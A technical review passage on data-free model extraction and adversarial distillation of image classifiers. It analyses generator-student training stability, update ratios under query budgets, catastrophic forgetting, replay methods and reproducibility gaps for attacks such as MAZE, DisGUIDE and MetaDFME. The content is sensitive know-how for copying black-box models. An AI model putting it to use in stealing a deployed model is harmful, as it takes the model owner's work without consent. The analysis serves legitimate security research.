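### When the student can match the victim

In one respect, the $xy$ game makes extraction look less stable than it is. Its minimising player can gain by overshooting because $xy$ can be negative, whereas a disagreement loss can't fall below zero. A closer toy model is the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2u^2$, where $s$ is the student's error and $u$ is the generator's setting. If both start at 1 and are updated simultaneously in steps of 0.1, they settle, with $s$ shrinking towards zero and $u$ rising and levelling off at about 1.45.

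But it settles only because the student has stopped making errors. Once $s = 0$, the loss is zero for every value of $u$, and nothing holds the generator in place. In a real attack, the student usually matches the victim only on the images it has seen, so noise in the gradient estimates can move the generator, without changing the loss much, until it produces images that the student gets wrong. In an ordinary GAN, the real images give the generator a fixed target to return to.

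### When it can't

If the student is too simple to match the victim, the generator can always find inputs on which they disagree. Suppose the possible inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, the victim returns its input unchanged, and the student can return only a constant $s$. The disagreement on input $u$ is $|u - s|$. The best constant is 0.5, which gives a maximum disagreement of 0.5, at inputs 0 and 1. If the generator then produces 0, the student lowers $s$ slightly, and the disagreement becomes largest at 1. A generator that could search every input would switch between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

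A generator that follows the gradient can fail in a different way. If it starts below $s$, it moves down to 0, and with small enough steps the student follows it there. The measured loss is then close to zero, although the student is wrong by 1 at the other end.

If the generator produces a single input, this game has no saddle point. The result depends on who moves second:

$$\min_s \max_u |u - s| = 0.5, \qquad \max_u \min_s |u - s| = 0$$

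If the student moves second, it can copy the victim on any one input. The min-max and max-min values must be equal when both players choose from bounded sets and the loss is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one. Deep networks don't generally satisfy the convexity and concavity conditions. A generator that produced 0 and 1 equally often would restore a saddle point at $s = 0.5$, but gradient steps are not guaranteed to find that mixture.

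Hao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *CDFKD-MFS*, a paper on distilling several teachers into one student, ran the adversarial distillation method of Fang and colleagues with students of different sizes. These are the results on CIFAR-100, with ordinary distillation on the real images for comparison:

| Teacher | Student | Student's parameters | Ordinary distillation | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
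| ResNet-18 | WRN-40-2 | 2.26 million | 75.9% | 45.1% |
| WRN-40-2 | ResNet-18 | 11.22 million | 77.9% | 49.9% |
| WRN-40-2 | WRN-16-2 | 0.70 million | 72.0% | 30.1% |
| WRN-40-2 | WRN-16-1 | 0.18 million | 66.0% | 10.5% |

With the WRN-40-2 teacher, the gap between the two methods grows from 28 points for the largest student to 55 for the smallest. This fits the idea that a weaker student gives the generator more to exploit. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, since the ResNet-18 student has about five times as many parameters as its teacher and still loses 28 points.

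The generated images seem to matter a great deal. DFED, another adversarial method, also makes the generator match the teachers' stored batch-normalisation statistics, and it brought the smallest student to 41.1%. DFED was designed to learn from several teachers, which may account for part of the gain, but the student could evidently learn far more than it did from a generator without this constraint.

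### Too fast and too slow

According to Fang and colleagues, when the student learns much more slowly than the generator, the generator tends to produce "abnormal" images, on which the teacher and student give extremely different outputs, and the distribution of images changes drastically. The student then trains on extreme cases that may have little to do with real images, and the generator may start producing different images before the student learns these.

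If the generator learns too slowly, it barely changes while the student takes many steps on its images. The student fits those images closely and learns little from further queries. Fang and colleagues warn that too many student steps in a row produce a heavily biased student, because the generated images aren't guaranteed to be useful for the real task. With the KL divergence, a close fit also weakens the gradient the generator needs to find new images.

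When the query budget is very small, an undertrained generator can be mistaken for a failure of balance. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* ran Truong and colleagues' attack and DisGUIDE with 5,000 queries each. Both generators produced similar noisy patterns, which the paper attributes to collapse and difficulty in converging. At Truong and colleagues' usual settings, 5,000 queries allow fewer than three generator updates. That generator had hardly begun to train, so the result is weak evidence about the stability of a full-length attack.

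### Why five student steps?

Solving the min-max objective as written would require many generator steps for every student step, so that the student always trained on the worst images available. Attacks usually take more student steps than generator steps, such as five to one, which brings the procedure closer to the max-min problem, in which the student is optimized against a fixed generator. The two problems have the same value if the student can match the victim exactly, but in the example with the constant student the values differ by 0.5.

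Fang and colleagues update the student several times before each generator update to help it converge, but keep the number of repeats small to avoid a biased student. They report that five student updates made training stable, but they don't compare five with other values. Hao and colleagues also use five on all three datasets, and cite Fang and colleagues for training the student more often than the generator.

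Truong and colleagues use five as well. They explain that more generator steps produce harder images sooner, but waste effort if the student doesn't see enough examples, and they say the balance "needs tuning". Their ablation studies vary the loss, the logit correction and the number of directions in the gradient estimate, but not this ratio.

The same number has different consequences in distillation and extraction. In distillation, extra steps cost only computing time. In extraction, they also use up queries. For an attack with a batch size of 256, one direction per gradient estimate and a budget of 20 million queries, the totals would be:

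| Student steps per generator step | Queries per iteration | Generator updates | Student updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 5 | 1,792 | 11,200 | 55,800 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 6,500 | 65,100 |

Increasing the student steps from five to ten gives the student only 17% more updates and the generator 42% fewer. Reducing them from five to one more than doubles the generator's updates and halves the student's. A ratio tuned for distillation may therefore not suit an attacker who pays for queries, though these figures don't establish which ratio produces the best copy.

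Attacks that train the generator on disagreement between two students avoid this trade-off, because their generator steps need no queries. Beetham and colleagues still keep the five-to-one ratio, while Nguyen and colleagues adopt DisGUIDE's one-to-one ratio.

Nguyen and colleagues do test something close to an update ratio. Before each batch of queries, their attack copies the generator, trains the copy for a few steps against the current students, and uses it to make the images. They varied the number of steps in attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10 million hard-label queries:

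| Steps taken by the copied generator | Final student accuracy | Duration of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 3.7 hours |
| 2 | 85.2% | 4.4 hours |
| 5 | 83.2% | 6.5 hours |

Two steps did best, which is consistent with a generator that can be either too slow or too fast, but the final figures may depend partly on when the attack stopped. With two steps, the student's average accuracy over the last quarter of the attack was 83.0%, about two points below its final accuracy, a difference as large as the gap between two steps and five. The accuracy curves for the three settings also looked much alike. The experiment gives a reason not to spend time on five steps, but it doesn't show that two is better than one.

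### Learning rates and batch sizes

Researchers also lower the learning rates as training goes on. Truong and colleagues start the student's rate at 0.1 and the generator's at 0.0005, and multiply both by 0.3 after 10%, 30% and 50% of the attack, so the student's rate ends at 0.0027. For CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues also start the student's rate at 0.1, and divide it by ten after 100 of the 500 epochs and again after 200.

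In Truong and colleagues' attack, both learning rates fall by the same factor at the same times, so the schedule slows training without favouring either network. In the $xy$ game, shrinking the steps this way would only hide the problem, because the players would stop somewhere on their circle instead of at the saddle point.

A schedule is more useful when the student can match the victim. The $\ell_1$ gradient doesn't shrink with the error, so a student with an error of 0.05 that always moves by 0.1 would alternate between errors of 0.05 and −0.05 indefinitely. Smaller steps let it get closer. Neither paper compares training with and without a schedule.

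Nguyen and colleagues tested the generator's learning rates in shorter attacks of 2 million queries. The student did worst when the copied generator had a learning rate of 0.1 and the permanent generator had a rate of 0.0001. They conclude that the copy should not learn faster than the permanent generator. The result is consistent with the idea that a generator that changes too quickly harms the student, but the permanent generator's low learning rate may also have contributed.

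Batch size also affects stability. Fang and colleagues found that small batches made the student less accurate and that larger ones helped considerably. They think a large batch gives a better estimate of the disagreement and so a steadier direction for the generator. They could enlarge the batch without limiting the number of updates, but an attacker with a fixed query budget can't, because doubling the batch from 256 to 512 halves the number of updates.

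Hao and colleagues let the batch-normalisation layers in their generator and student update their stored averages and variances throughout training, even while one network's weights are frozen. This requires no extra queries. They report that it makes training more stable because each network can adjust to changes in the other, but they don't test this in their ablation studies. An attacker could use the same method because they control both networks.

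### A loss that slows the generator down

Fang and colleagues also propose a change to the generator's loss that reduces its steps when disagreement is large. The student still minimises the average disagreement $\mathcal{L}$, but the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log(\mathcal{L} + 1)$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_G}\mathcal{L}_G = -\frac{\nabla_{\theta_G}\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L} + 1}$$

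so the generator moves in the same direction as before, but the gradient is divided by $\mathcal{L} + 1$. At $\mathcal{L} = 0.1$ the divisor is 1.1, and the gradient keeps 91% of its length. At $\mathcal{L} = 9$ the divisor is 10, and only 10% is left. A generator that has found extreme disagreement therefore slows down and gives the student time to catch up, while one that has found little disagreement trains almost normally.

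The formula takes the logarithm of the average disagreement over the whole batch, so every image's gradient shrinks by the same factor. An extreme image therefore has as much influence relative to the others as it would without the logarithm.

The optimiser probably also weakens the effect. Fang and colleagues train the generator with Adam, which rescales each step using gradient sizes averaged over roughly a thousand updates. If disagreement stayed near 9 for several thousand updates, Adam would cancel most of the logarithm's tenfold reduction in the gradient. If disagreement jumped from 0.1 to 9 within a few updates, Adam's average would still reflect the earlier gradients, and the logarithm would limit the generator's updates. With Adam, the loss therefore mainly protects against sudden jumps in disagreement.

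Fang and colleagues recommend the logarithmic loss for segmentation but prefer the plain loss for classification. They reason that every pixel contributes to the estimate of $\mathcal{L}$ in segmentation, but only a few samples do in classification, which makes the divisor unreliable there. A batch of 64 segmentation images of 128 by 128 pixels contains about a million predictions, compared with 256 for a CIFAR-10 batch, although neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

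Even so, the explanation isn't fully convincing, because the error in step length seems too small to matter. If disagreement varies from image to image by as much as its average, the mean over 256 images is typically off by about 6%, and the divisor by less. The logarithm may suit segmentation better for some other reason, but Fang and colleagues don't report results with and without it on either task.

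They say that without the logarithm, the learning rate needs careful adjustment to keep training stable. That is a bigger problem for an attacker than for someone distilling their own model. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets leave out the queries used for tuning, and that preliminary experiments suggest accuracy can be sensitive to the settings. Trying three update ratios at 20 million queries each would take 60 million queries, and the attacker would still have no test images for choosing among the three students.

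## Drift of the synthetic data and forgetting by the student

The student's training images change throughout the attack, even with carefully controlled step sizes, because every generator update alters them. Researchers call this distribution drift. As the student fits the new images, it can lose accuracy on earlier ones. Its accuracy on real photographs then rises and falls, which an attacker without test images can't see.

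### How the student forgets

A neural network that learns new material often gets worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Binici, Pham and colleagues (2021) argue in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* that adversarial distillation is prone to this problem. Once the student matches the teacher on one set of images, an ideal generator moves on to a set that shares no images with the first.

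This explains why the images change, but a student could in principle learn each new set without losing the last. It forgets because its predictions for different images depend on the same weights. Consider a student with two weights that returns $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The victim returns 1 for input A, which is $(1, 0)$, and 0 for input B, which is $(1, 1)$. The student trains on one input at a time until the error on that input is zero:

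| Input used for training | Student's weights afterwards | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75, −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Weights of 1 and −1 would fit both inputs, so the student has enough capacity. But both inputs use the first weight, and each correction partly undoes the previous one.

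The errors still halve with each round, because training keeps returning to the forgotten input. A generator that maximises disagreement returns to forgotten images automatically if it can find the largest error, since the student's error on those images rises again. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* describes the generator as having to make up for lost knowledge as well as explore new inputs. Relearning only takes extra time in distillation, but in extraction the attacker has to pay for answers to images much like those the victim has already labelled. A real generator also follows the local slope of the loss, so it may not return to the forgotten images at all.

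Binici and colleagues illustrate forgetting with a teacher that sorts points on a plane into three classes. The synthetic points move from epoch to epoch, and after the third epoch the student has lost most of what it had learned about one class. They add that generated images may resemble real ones by chance for a while. Once the student has learned those images, the generator produces different ones, and the student can forget the boundaries it needs to classify real data.

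GANs also suffer from forgetting, but Do, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* that it is less severe. A GAN's discriminator sees real images from a fixed collection throughout training, which limits the effect of changes in the generated images. The student in data-free distillation or extraction sees only generated images, which keep changing.

### Choosing when to stop

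Anyone with a test set can save the student regularly and keep the version that scores best. Without one, the quality of the student depends on when training stops. *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (Binici, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) includes a plot of a CIFAR-10 run using Fang and colleagues' distillation method. The student peaked in epoch 8 of 100 and then got worse, so anyone who trained it longer and kept the final version would have had a poorer student.

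In Nguyen and colleagues' run of DisGUIDE, an extraction attack that trains its generator on disagreement between two students, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker limited to 7.4 million queries would have kept the less accurate student, with nothing to indicate that another 1.4 million would produce a much better one.

They tentatively attribute such swings to distribution drift. The student's learning rate may also contribute, since it starts at 0.1 and large steps can make accuracy fluctuate even on fixed data.

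An attacker who keeps old queries can check for some of this forgetting without new queries, by measuring how often the student still matches the victim's stored answers. A sudden fall in agreement would be a reason to continue training. But the check covers only synthetic images, and a student could match the victim on all of them while getting worse on photographs.

Because the stopping point is arbitrary, Binici and colleagues treat it as random in their 2022 paper. They judge a method by the mean and variance of the student's accuracy over all epochs, not its peak. This better reflects what someone without test images can expect, but the mean also penalises slow learning. On CIFAR-100, a student trained on the real images peaked at 77.1% and averaged 71.3%. The real images don't drift, so most of the six-point gap must come from the early epochs, when any student is still inaccurate.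 CMI, a distillation method that stores every image it generates, peaked at 77.0% but averaged only 55.2%, largely because its student improved slowly. Averages over the later part of a run are more informative, since nobody would stop in the first few epochs.

### Replaying stored queries

The simplest remedy is to store old images with the victim's answers and train the student on them again. The stored answers remain correct because the victim doesn't change during the attack.

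In MAZE, Kariyappa and colleagues store every image from the student's training phase. After five steps on new images, the student takes ten more on batches drawn at random from the store. They say this replay reduces forgetting and keeps the generator from wasting queries on images like its earlier ones, because the student still classifies those correctly.

Replay raised the student's accuracy by 7.3% on average, but some of the gain may come from extra training rather than less forgetting, because the student takes fifteen steps per iteration with replay and only five without. A fairer test would give the student without replay ten more steps per iteration on its newest images.

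Random draws also favour the oldest images. In MAZE, an image stored a tenth of the way through the attack appears in about 4.6 replay batches on average by the end, compared with 1.4 for one stored halfway through. The oldest images come from the least trained generator, so they may be the least useful. Replay also requires storage. With a budget of 30 million queries, MAZE collects about 9.4 million images, which would take up 29 gigabytes at one byte per colour value. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, their attack and DisGUIDE both limit the store to a million images.

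*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate store of images for each class the victim has returned so far and draws equal numbers from each store for every replay batch. When a store is full, new images tend to replace those with the lowest training loss, so images that are difficult for the student stay longer. This should work better than random replacement if those are also the images the student is likely to forget.

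The attack also uses several generators, each producing part of every batch, so that one generator's mistakes don't spoil all the training data. It generates more images than it needs and sends the victim a class-balanced selection on which the two students disagree strongly. With hard labels and the same query budgets as DisGUIDE, its final accuracy was 1.35 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 5.73 points higher on CIFAR-100. These gains come from all three changes together, so they don't show how much the improved replay contributes.

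### Replay in distillation

The evidence for replay is less consistent in distillation. In their 2021 paper, Binici and colleagues stored at most ten batches of old images. Every five epochs, a new batch replaced a randomly chosen old one, and the student trained on both new and stored images at every step. Adding the store to the same method raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.3% to 92.9% on Fashion-MNIST, but lowered it from 95.4% to 95.0% on SVHN.

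The store helped more with stability. On MNIST, accuracy fluctuated less with a store of any tested size than without one, and larger stores gave smoother curves. Replacing a batch every epoch caused larger fluctuations than replacing one every five epochs, probably because images didn't stay in the store long enough. Replacing batches less often than that also gave worse results, perhaps because the store missed some useful images.

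In their 2022 paper, Binici and colleagues replace the stored images with a second generator that produces similar ones, a method called generative replay. The second generator is part of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image to a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Feeding random vectors to the decoder produces images that should resemble the old ones. The autoencoder trains on a mixture of new images and its own earlier output, because otherwise it too would forget.

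The standard autoencoder worked poorly. The teacher's average confidence was 72% on the original synthetic images but only 14% on the autoencoder's imitations. The standard loss compares images pixel by pixel, and Binici and colleagues found that a little noise changed the teacher's label for synthetic images much more often than for real ones. The teacher can therefore label two synthetic images differently even when they look almost identical. Adding a loss term that compares the teacher's internal features improved the results. The autoencoder takes up about 2 megabytes, compared with 20 for the stored images in their colour-image experiments.

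Both kinds of replay simply add the loss on old images to the loss on new ones, and a step that lowers one may raise the other. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* changes the student's update to make such conflicts less likely. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on new images and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ the loss on replayed ones. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_S) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\big(\theta_S - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_S)\big)$$

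The second term is the loss on old images after a trial step on the new ones. For a small step it is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_S) - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_S) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_S)$$

The dot product is positive when a gradient step on the new images also improves the student on the old ones. Minimising the whole expression therefore favours weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions. The extra computation involves only the student, so an attacker could use this update with stored queries.

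The same paper compares these approaches using a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. The table gives the student's mean test accuracy over the last fifth of training. The standard deviation across epochs, calculated from the published variances, is in brackets. "Aligned" means the student used the modified update.

| Replay | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
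| None | 95.7% (0.2) | 92.3% (0.6) | 75.9% (0.4) | 44.4% (0.9) |
| Stored images | 81.7% (3.9) | 92.3% (0.6) | 75.5% (0.4) | 46.2% (1.3) |
| Stored images, aligned | 95.6% (0.2) | 93.1% (0.6) | 76.5% (0.4) | 46.5% (1.0) |
| Autoencoder | 95.9% (0.2) | 92.9% (0.4) | 76.5% (0.3) | 48.3% (1.2) |
| Autoencoder, aligned | 95.9% (0.2) | 93.5% (0.4) | 76.8% (0.3) | 48.5% (1.1) |

On SVHN, plain replay of stored images was 14 points worse than no replay, although the aligned update made up nearly all of that gap. On the other datasets, the differences are mostly small. Even without replay, accuracy in the last fifth of training varied by less than a point on all four datasets, perhaps because learning rates are usually low by then. So the run that peaked in epoch 8 is probably not typical of distillation.

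Generative replay is less attractive in extraction because the autoencoder's images are new and the attacker has to pay the victim to label them, whereas stored queries already have labels. The feature-matching term also requires access to the teacher's internal layers.

### A slowly averaged generator

Another way to limit drift is to add images from a generator that changes slowly. Do and colleagues keep a second copy of the generator, whose weights $\tilde{\theta}_G$ are a running average of the main generator's weights $\theta_G$:

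$$\tilde{\theta}_G \leftarrow \mu\,\tilde{\theta}_G + (1 - \mu)\,\theta_G$$

The student trains equally on images from the current generator and from its moving-average copy. With the paper's usual setting of $\mu = 0.95$, each round moves the copy's weights 5% of the way towards the current generator's, and a past version's influence halves about every 14 rounds. The copy therefore retains the recent past but little from the start of training. Because it averages the generators' weights and not their images, it also may not reproduce what the older generators made.

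They compared their method with training on new images alone and with a store of 8,192 old images, using the same settings for all three:

| Dataset | New images only | Stored images added | Averaged generator added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.6% | 61.3% | 64.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.8% | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet | 41.2% | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Places365 | 41.8% | 42.4% | 43.7% |
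| Food101 | 60.4% | 61.3% | 61.7% |

The averaged generator did best on every dataset, while stored images helped only on the last three. Do et al. attribute the poor results with stored images on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet mainly to cuts in the student's learning rate. The loss on stored images jumped after a cut and couldn't come back down when the new rate was too low.

They also tested whether the averaged generator drifts less. They took a student from 10 or 50 steps earlier and measured its disagreement with the teacher on current images from each generator. Disagreement was lower on the averaged generator's images, as expected if they resemble images the student had already seen. However, it would also be lower if those images were easier.

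The student learns less when the synthetic data is too stable. At $\mu = 1$, the averaged copy of the generator keeps its random starting weights, and the student reached only about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-100. When the student trained only on the averaged generator's images, it improved for some epochs and then stopped because those images had become too easy for it.

The method adds about 40% to the training time in distillation. In extraction, it would also add queries. With Truong and colleagues' schedule, labelling an extra batch at each of the five student steps would increase the number of queries per iteration from 1,792 to 3,072. An attacker could avoid this increase by taking half of each batch from each generator, but the student would then see fewer new images.

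### A starting point for the generator

Nguyen and colleagues designed their attack, MetaDFME, to reduce drift without extra queries. It draws on meta-learning, a way to find starting weights that a network can adapt to a new task in a few steps. In MetaDFME, each task is to produce images that are useful to the students in their current state.

Each iteration begins with a temporary copy of the permanent generator. The copy takes $p$ gradient steps to lower the generator's loss $\mathcal{L}_G$, which rewards disagreement between the two students and an even spread of classes. This is the inner update:

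$$\theta^{(0)} = \theta_G, \qquad \theta^{(k)} = \theta^{(k-1)} - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_G\big(\theta^{(k-1)}\big), \quad k = 1, \dots, p$$

Nguyen and colleagues use $p = 2$. The adapted copy generates the images, the victim labels them, and the students train on these and on replayed queries.

The permanent generator should be a good place to start from, so its goal is a low loss after adaptation:

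$$\min_{\theta_G} \mathcal{L}_G\big(\theta^{(p)}\big)$$

The exact gradient is expensive because it depends on how the adapted weights change with the starting weights, which involves second derivatives. Nguyen and colleagues use a shortcut from an earlier meta-learning method called Reptile. They treat the difference between the adapted and starting weights as the direction to move in, which gives the outer update:

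$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \epsilon\big(\theta^{(p)} - \theta_G\big)$$

For example, if adaptation moves a weight from 1.00 to 1.20 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permanent weight becomes 1.02. If the next adaptation lowers the weight by 0.20, the two changes cancel. If adaptation keeps moving the weight in the same direction, the changes add up. The permanent generator should therefore accumulate changes that are useful across many iterations, while the temporary copy adds those useful for the current students.

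MetaDFME's outer update has the same form as Do and colleagues' running average, with $\epsilon$ in place of $1 - \mu$. However, their main generator continues from its latest weights, while MetaDFME discards the adapted copy and starts again from the permanent generator.

It isn't clear how closely the experiments follow this formula. Nguyen and colleagues use Adam to train both the permanent generator, with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and the copy, with a rate of 0.0001. Adam rescales its steps, so if it is also applied to the weight difference in the outer update, the permanent generator could move much further than the copy did. The images might then change a lot between iterations.

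### How stable is MetaDFME?

With 10 million hard-label queries, MetaDFME reached a final accuracy of 85.24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.82% for DisGUIDE. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 56.42% and 50.21%. On SVHN, with 2 million queries, the two were nearly equal at 95.66% and 95.40%. DisGUIDE's own paper reports 87.9% on CIFAR-10 with fewer queries, so the comparison holds only for this setup.

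To measure stability, Nguyen and colleagues divided each attack into four equal parts and calculated the student's mean accuracy in each, with a 95% confidence interval:

| Part of the query budget | CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10, MetaDFME | CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100, MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90 ± 3.48 | 54.39 ± 5.50 | 12.94 ± 1.71 | 21.76 ± 3.27 |
| Second quarter | 61.20 ± 2.01 | 76.37 ± 0.46 | 27.39 ± 1.63 | 45.35 ± 0.63 |
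| Third quarter | 73.40 ± 0.80 | 81.52 ± 0.25 | 38.21 ± 0.63 | 53.46 ± 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 80.94 ± 0.73 | 82.95 ± 0.35 | 46.47 ± 0.78 | 55.54 ± 0.18 |

MetaDFME has the higher mean throughout and the narrower interval from the second quarter on. These intervals describe the uncertainty of the mean, and the accuracies an attacker might get by stopping at random vary more widely. Nguyen and colleagues tested the student every 200 iterations, which gives about 49 measurements per quarter if each iteration uses one batch of 256 queries. The standard deviation of the individual measurements is then about 3.6 times the figure after the ± sign. For the second quarter on CIFAR-10, this is about 7.2 points for DisGUIDE and 1.6 for MetaDFME.

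The intervals also reflect both oscillation and steady improvement. DisGUIDE's averages suggest that its student gained about 16 points during the second quarter on CIFAR-10. A smooth rise of that size would alone produce an interval of about ±1.3. Removing the effect of that rise leaves a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, still more than three times MetaDFME's, so the difference in stability during that quarter seems real.

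In the first quarter, MetaDFME has the wider interval on both datasets. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator is still searching for shared features, so its images drift more. Fast learning is a simpler explanation, since a smooth rise from chance to 76% on CIFAR-10 would give an interval of about ±5.3, close to the reported ±5.50. Slow learning narrows the interval. Truong and colleagues' attack had the narrowest interval of all, ±0.16, in the third quarter on CIFAR-100, when its mean accuracy was only 22%.

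The table is also hard to reconcile with the drop in DisGUIDE's accuracy to 51.43% after 7.4 million queries. That measurement falls in the third quarter, where the mean is 73.40%. With 49 measurements, a single value that low would widen the interval to about ±0.9 even if all the others were identical, but the table reports ±0.80. The drop and the table probably come from different runs, in which case DisGUIDE's stability varies from run to run. A better test of stability would repeat the attack with several random seeds and compare each result with the student's recent average.

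It is also unclear whether meta-learning makes the attack stable. With one adaptation step, the weight difference is just an ordinary generator step, so it gives the Reptile update no extra information. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues tested one, two and five steps, the three accuracy curves looked similar, and the one-step version finished slightly below DisGUIDE. MetaDFME's higher final accuracy could therefore come from a second generator step, and its smoother curve from other settings, such as the learning rates. Running DisGUIDE with two generator steps and MetaDFME's learning rates would help test these explanations.

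Nguyen and colleagues don't measure how much the generated images shift from one iteration to the next, so the evidence for reduced drift is indirect. They acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the shared features are, or whether every dataset has them. The test by Do and colleagues, which uses an earlier version of the student, could be adapted to check whether drift is reduced. It would need only the attacker's saved students and the victim's labels for the current images, which would replace the teacher's probabilities.

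## What the reported accuracies depend on

When researchers rerun another group's attack, the student's accuracy is sometimes 30 or 40 percentage points lower than first reported, which is far more than the gap between most rival methods. The causes include differences in the scale of the input images, the victim, and the rule for choosing which version of the student to report. The victim's owner can also lower the accuracy on purpose.

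### One attack, several results

Several papers use Truong and colleagues' soft-label attack as a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with their own attack, MetaDFME. Two other groups ran it on undefended victims before testing their defences: Cheng and colleagues, and Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) in *MisGUIDE*.

| Dataset | Who ran the attack | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
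|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Truong and colleagues | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cheng and colleagues | 20 million | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gurve and colleagues | about 20 million | 95.5% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nguyen and colleagues | 30 million | 95.6% | 59.1% |
| MNIST | Cheng and colleagues | 2 million | 98.9% | 96.7% |
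| MNIST | Nguyen and colleagues | 3 million | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cheng and colleagues | 200 million | 76.7% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Nguyen and colleagues | 30 million | 77.3% | 24.3% |

Both defence papers used published code for the attack and came within a point of the original 88.1% on CIFAR-10, so that result seems sound under the original conditions. Nguyen and colleagues' student scored 31 points below the original at the same budget. On MNIST, their student scored 41 points below Cheng and colleagues' student, even though both groups copied a LeNet into a half-sized LeNet. The CIFAR-100 gap is easier to explain, because Cheng and colleagues used nearly seven times as many queries.

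The discrepancy is even larger for MAZE. Kariyappa and colleagues report 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries. They declined a request for their code from Truong and colleagues, who worked from the paper alone and reached at most 45.6% with 20 million queries.

The smaller budget may explain some of this, since Kariyappa and colleagues needed around 30 million queries to reach about 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 95% of their victim's accuracy. The loss function explains little of the rest, because Truong and colleagues' attack reached 76.7% with the KL divergence that MAZE uses. Using ten directions per gradient estimate can't be the main cause either, since Truong and colleagues' attack reached 85% with ten directions and the same 20 million queries. The remaining possible causes are the generator's optimiser, its learning rate, or some detail missing from the paper.

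The reproduction did much better on SVHN, where it reached 91.1% with 2 million queries. This is 95% of the victim's accuracy, and Kariyappa and colleagues needed about 5 million queries to reach that level. But random noise alone gives about 84% on SVHN, so a student can score well there even if the generator has learned very little. The SVHN result is therefore weak evidence that the reproduction worked. Truong and colleagues' attack reached 86.3% on SVHN in Nguyen and colleagues' test, which is also a poor result because it is only about 2 points above the accuracy from noise.

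### When the generator and victim use different scales

Nguyen and colleagues' low figures may come partly from the scale of the victim's training images. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers convert these numbers to a smaller range before training a network, using one of several conventions. The last column below uses the 0-to-1 values after subtracting an average of 0.5 and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25, both typical for photographs.

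| Colour value in the file | Scaled to −1 to 1 | Scaled to 0 to 1 | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (darkest) | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 127.5 (middle) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 255 (brightest) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The generator's final tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1. If the victim learned from images on that scale, every output is a valid pixel value. If the victim learned from values between 0 and 1, an output of −0.5 is darker than black, which no real image contains. The victim still returns an answer, so the student learns partly from such inputs. If the victim learned from standardised images, the generator can produce only the middle half of the brightness range, so its images contain neither black nor white.

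Kariyappa and colleagues assume that valid inputs lie between −1 and 1, and Truong and colleagues use the same range. According to Nguyen and colleagues, DisGUIDE also scaled the victim's data to match the generator, but the DisGUIDE paper doesn't mention it. Nguyen and colleagues object that an attacker can rarely know a black-box victim's exact input range, so they don't match the scales in any of their experiments, including their reruns of other attacks.

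DisGUIDE's accuracy was also lower in their tests than in its own paper. With 10 million hard-label queries on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 as both victim and student, it was 50.2% rather than 62.0%.

The objection applies to a service that accepts raw numbers, but a service that accepts ordinary image files does the scaling itself. The attacker can then convert the generator's output to the range from 0 to 255 without knowing how the victim scales its inputs. Rounding to whole numbers would still interfere with gradient estimates, but would do little harm to attacks that train the generator only on the students.

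Nguyen and colleagues also changed other settings and didn't test scaling by itself. They give 0.1 as the generator's initial learning rate with the Adam optimiser. If they used that rate for Truong and colleagues' attack too, it was 200 times the original 0.0005, which could easily make the generator unstable. Their MNIST victim was also less accurate than Cheng and colleagues'. Running the published code twice, changing only the victim's input range, would show how much of the 31-point gap comes from scaling.

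### Different victims and students

The accuracy of the copy also depends on which networks the researchers choose. In Cheng and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 tests, changing only the student's architecture changed the accuracy from 87.4% to 73.9%. On MNIST, where they varied only the student's size, accuracy varied much less, from 98.8% with a full-sized LeNet to 94.6% with the smallest version.

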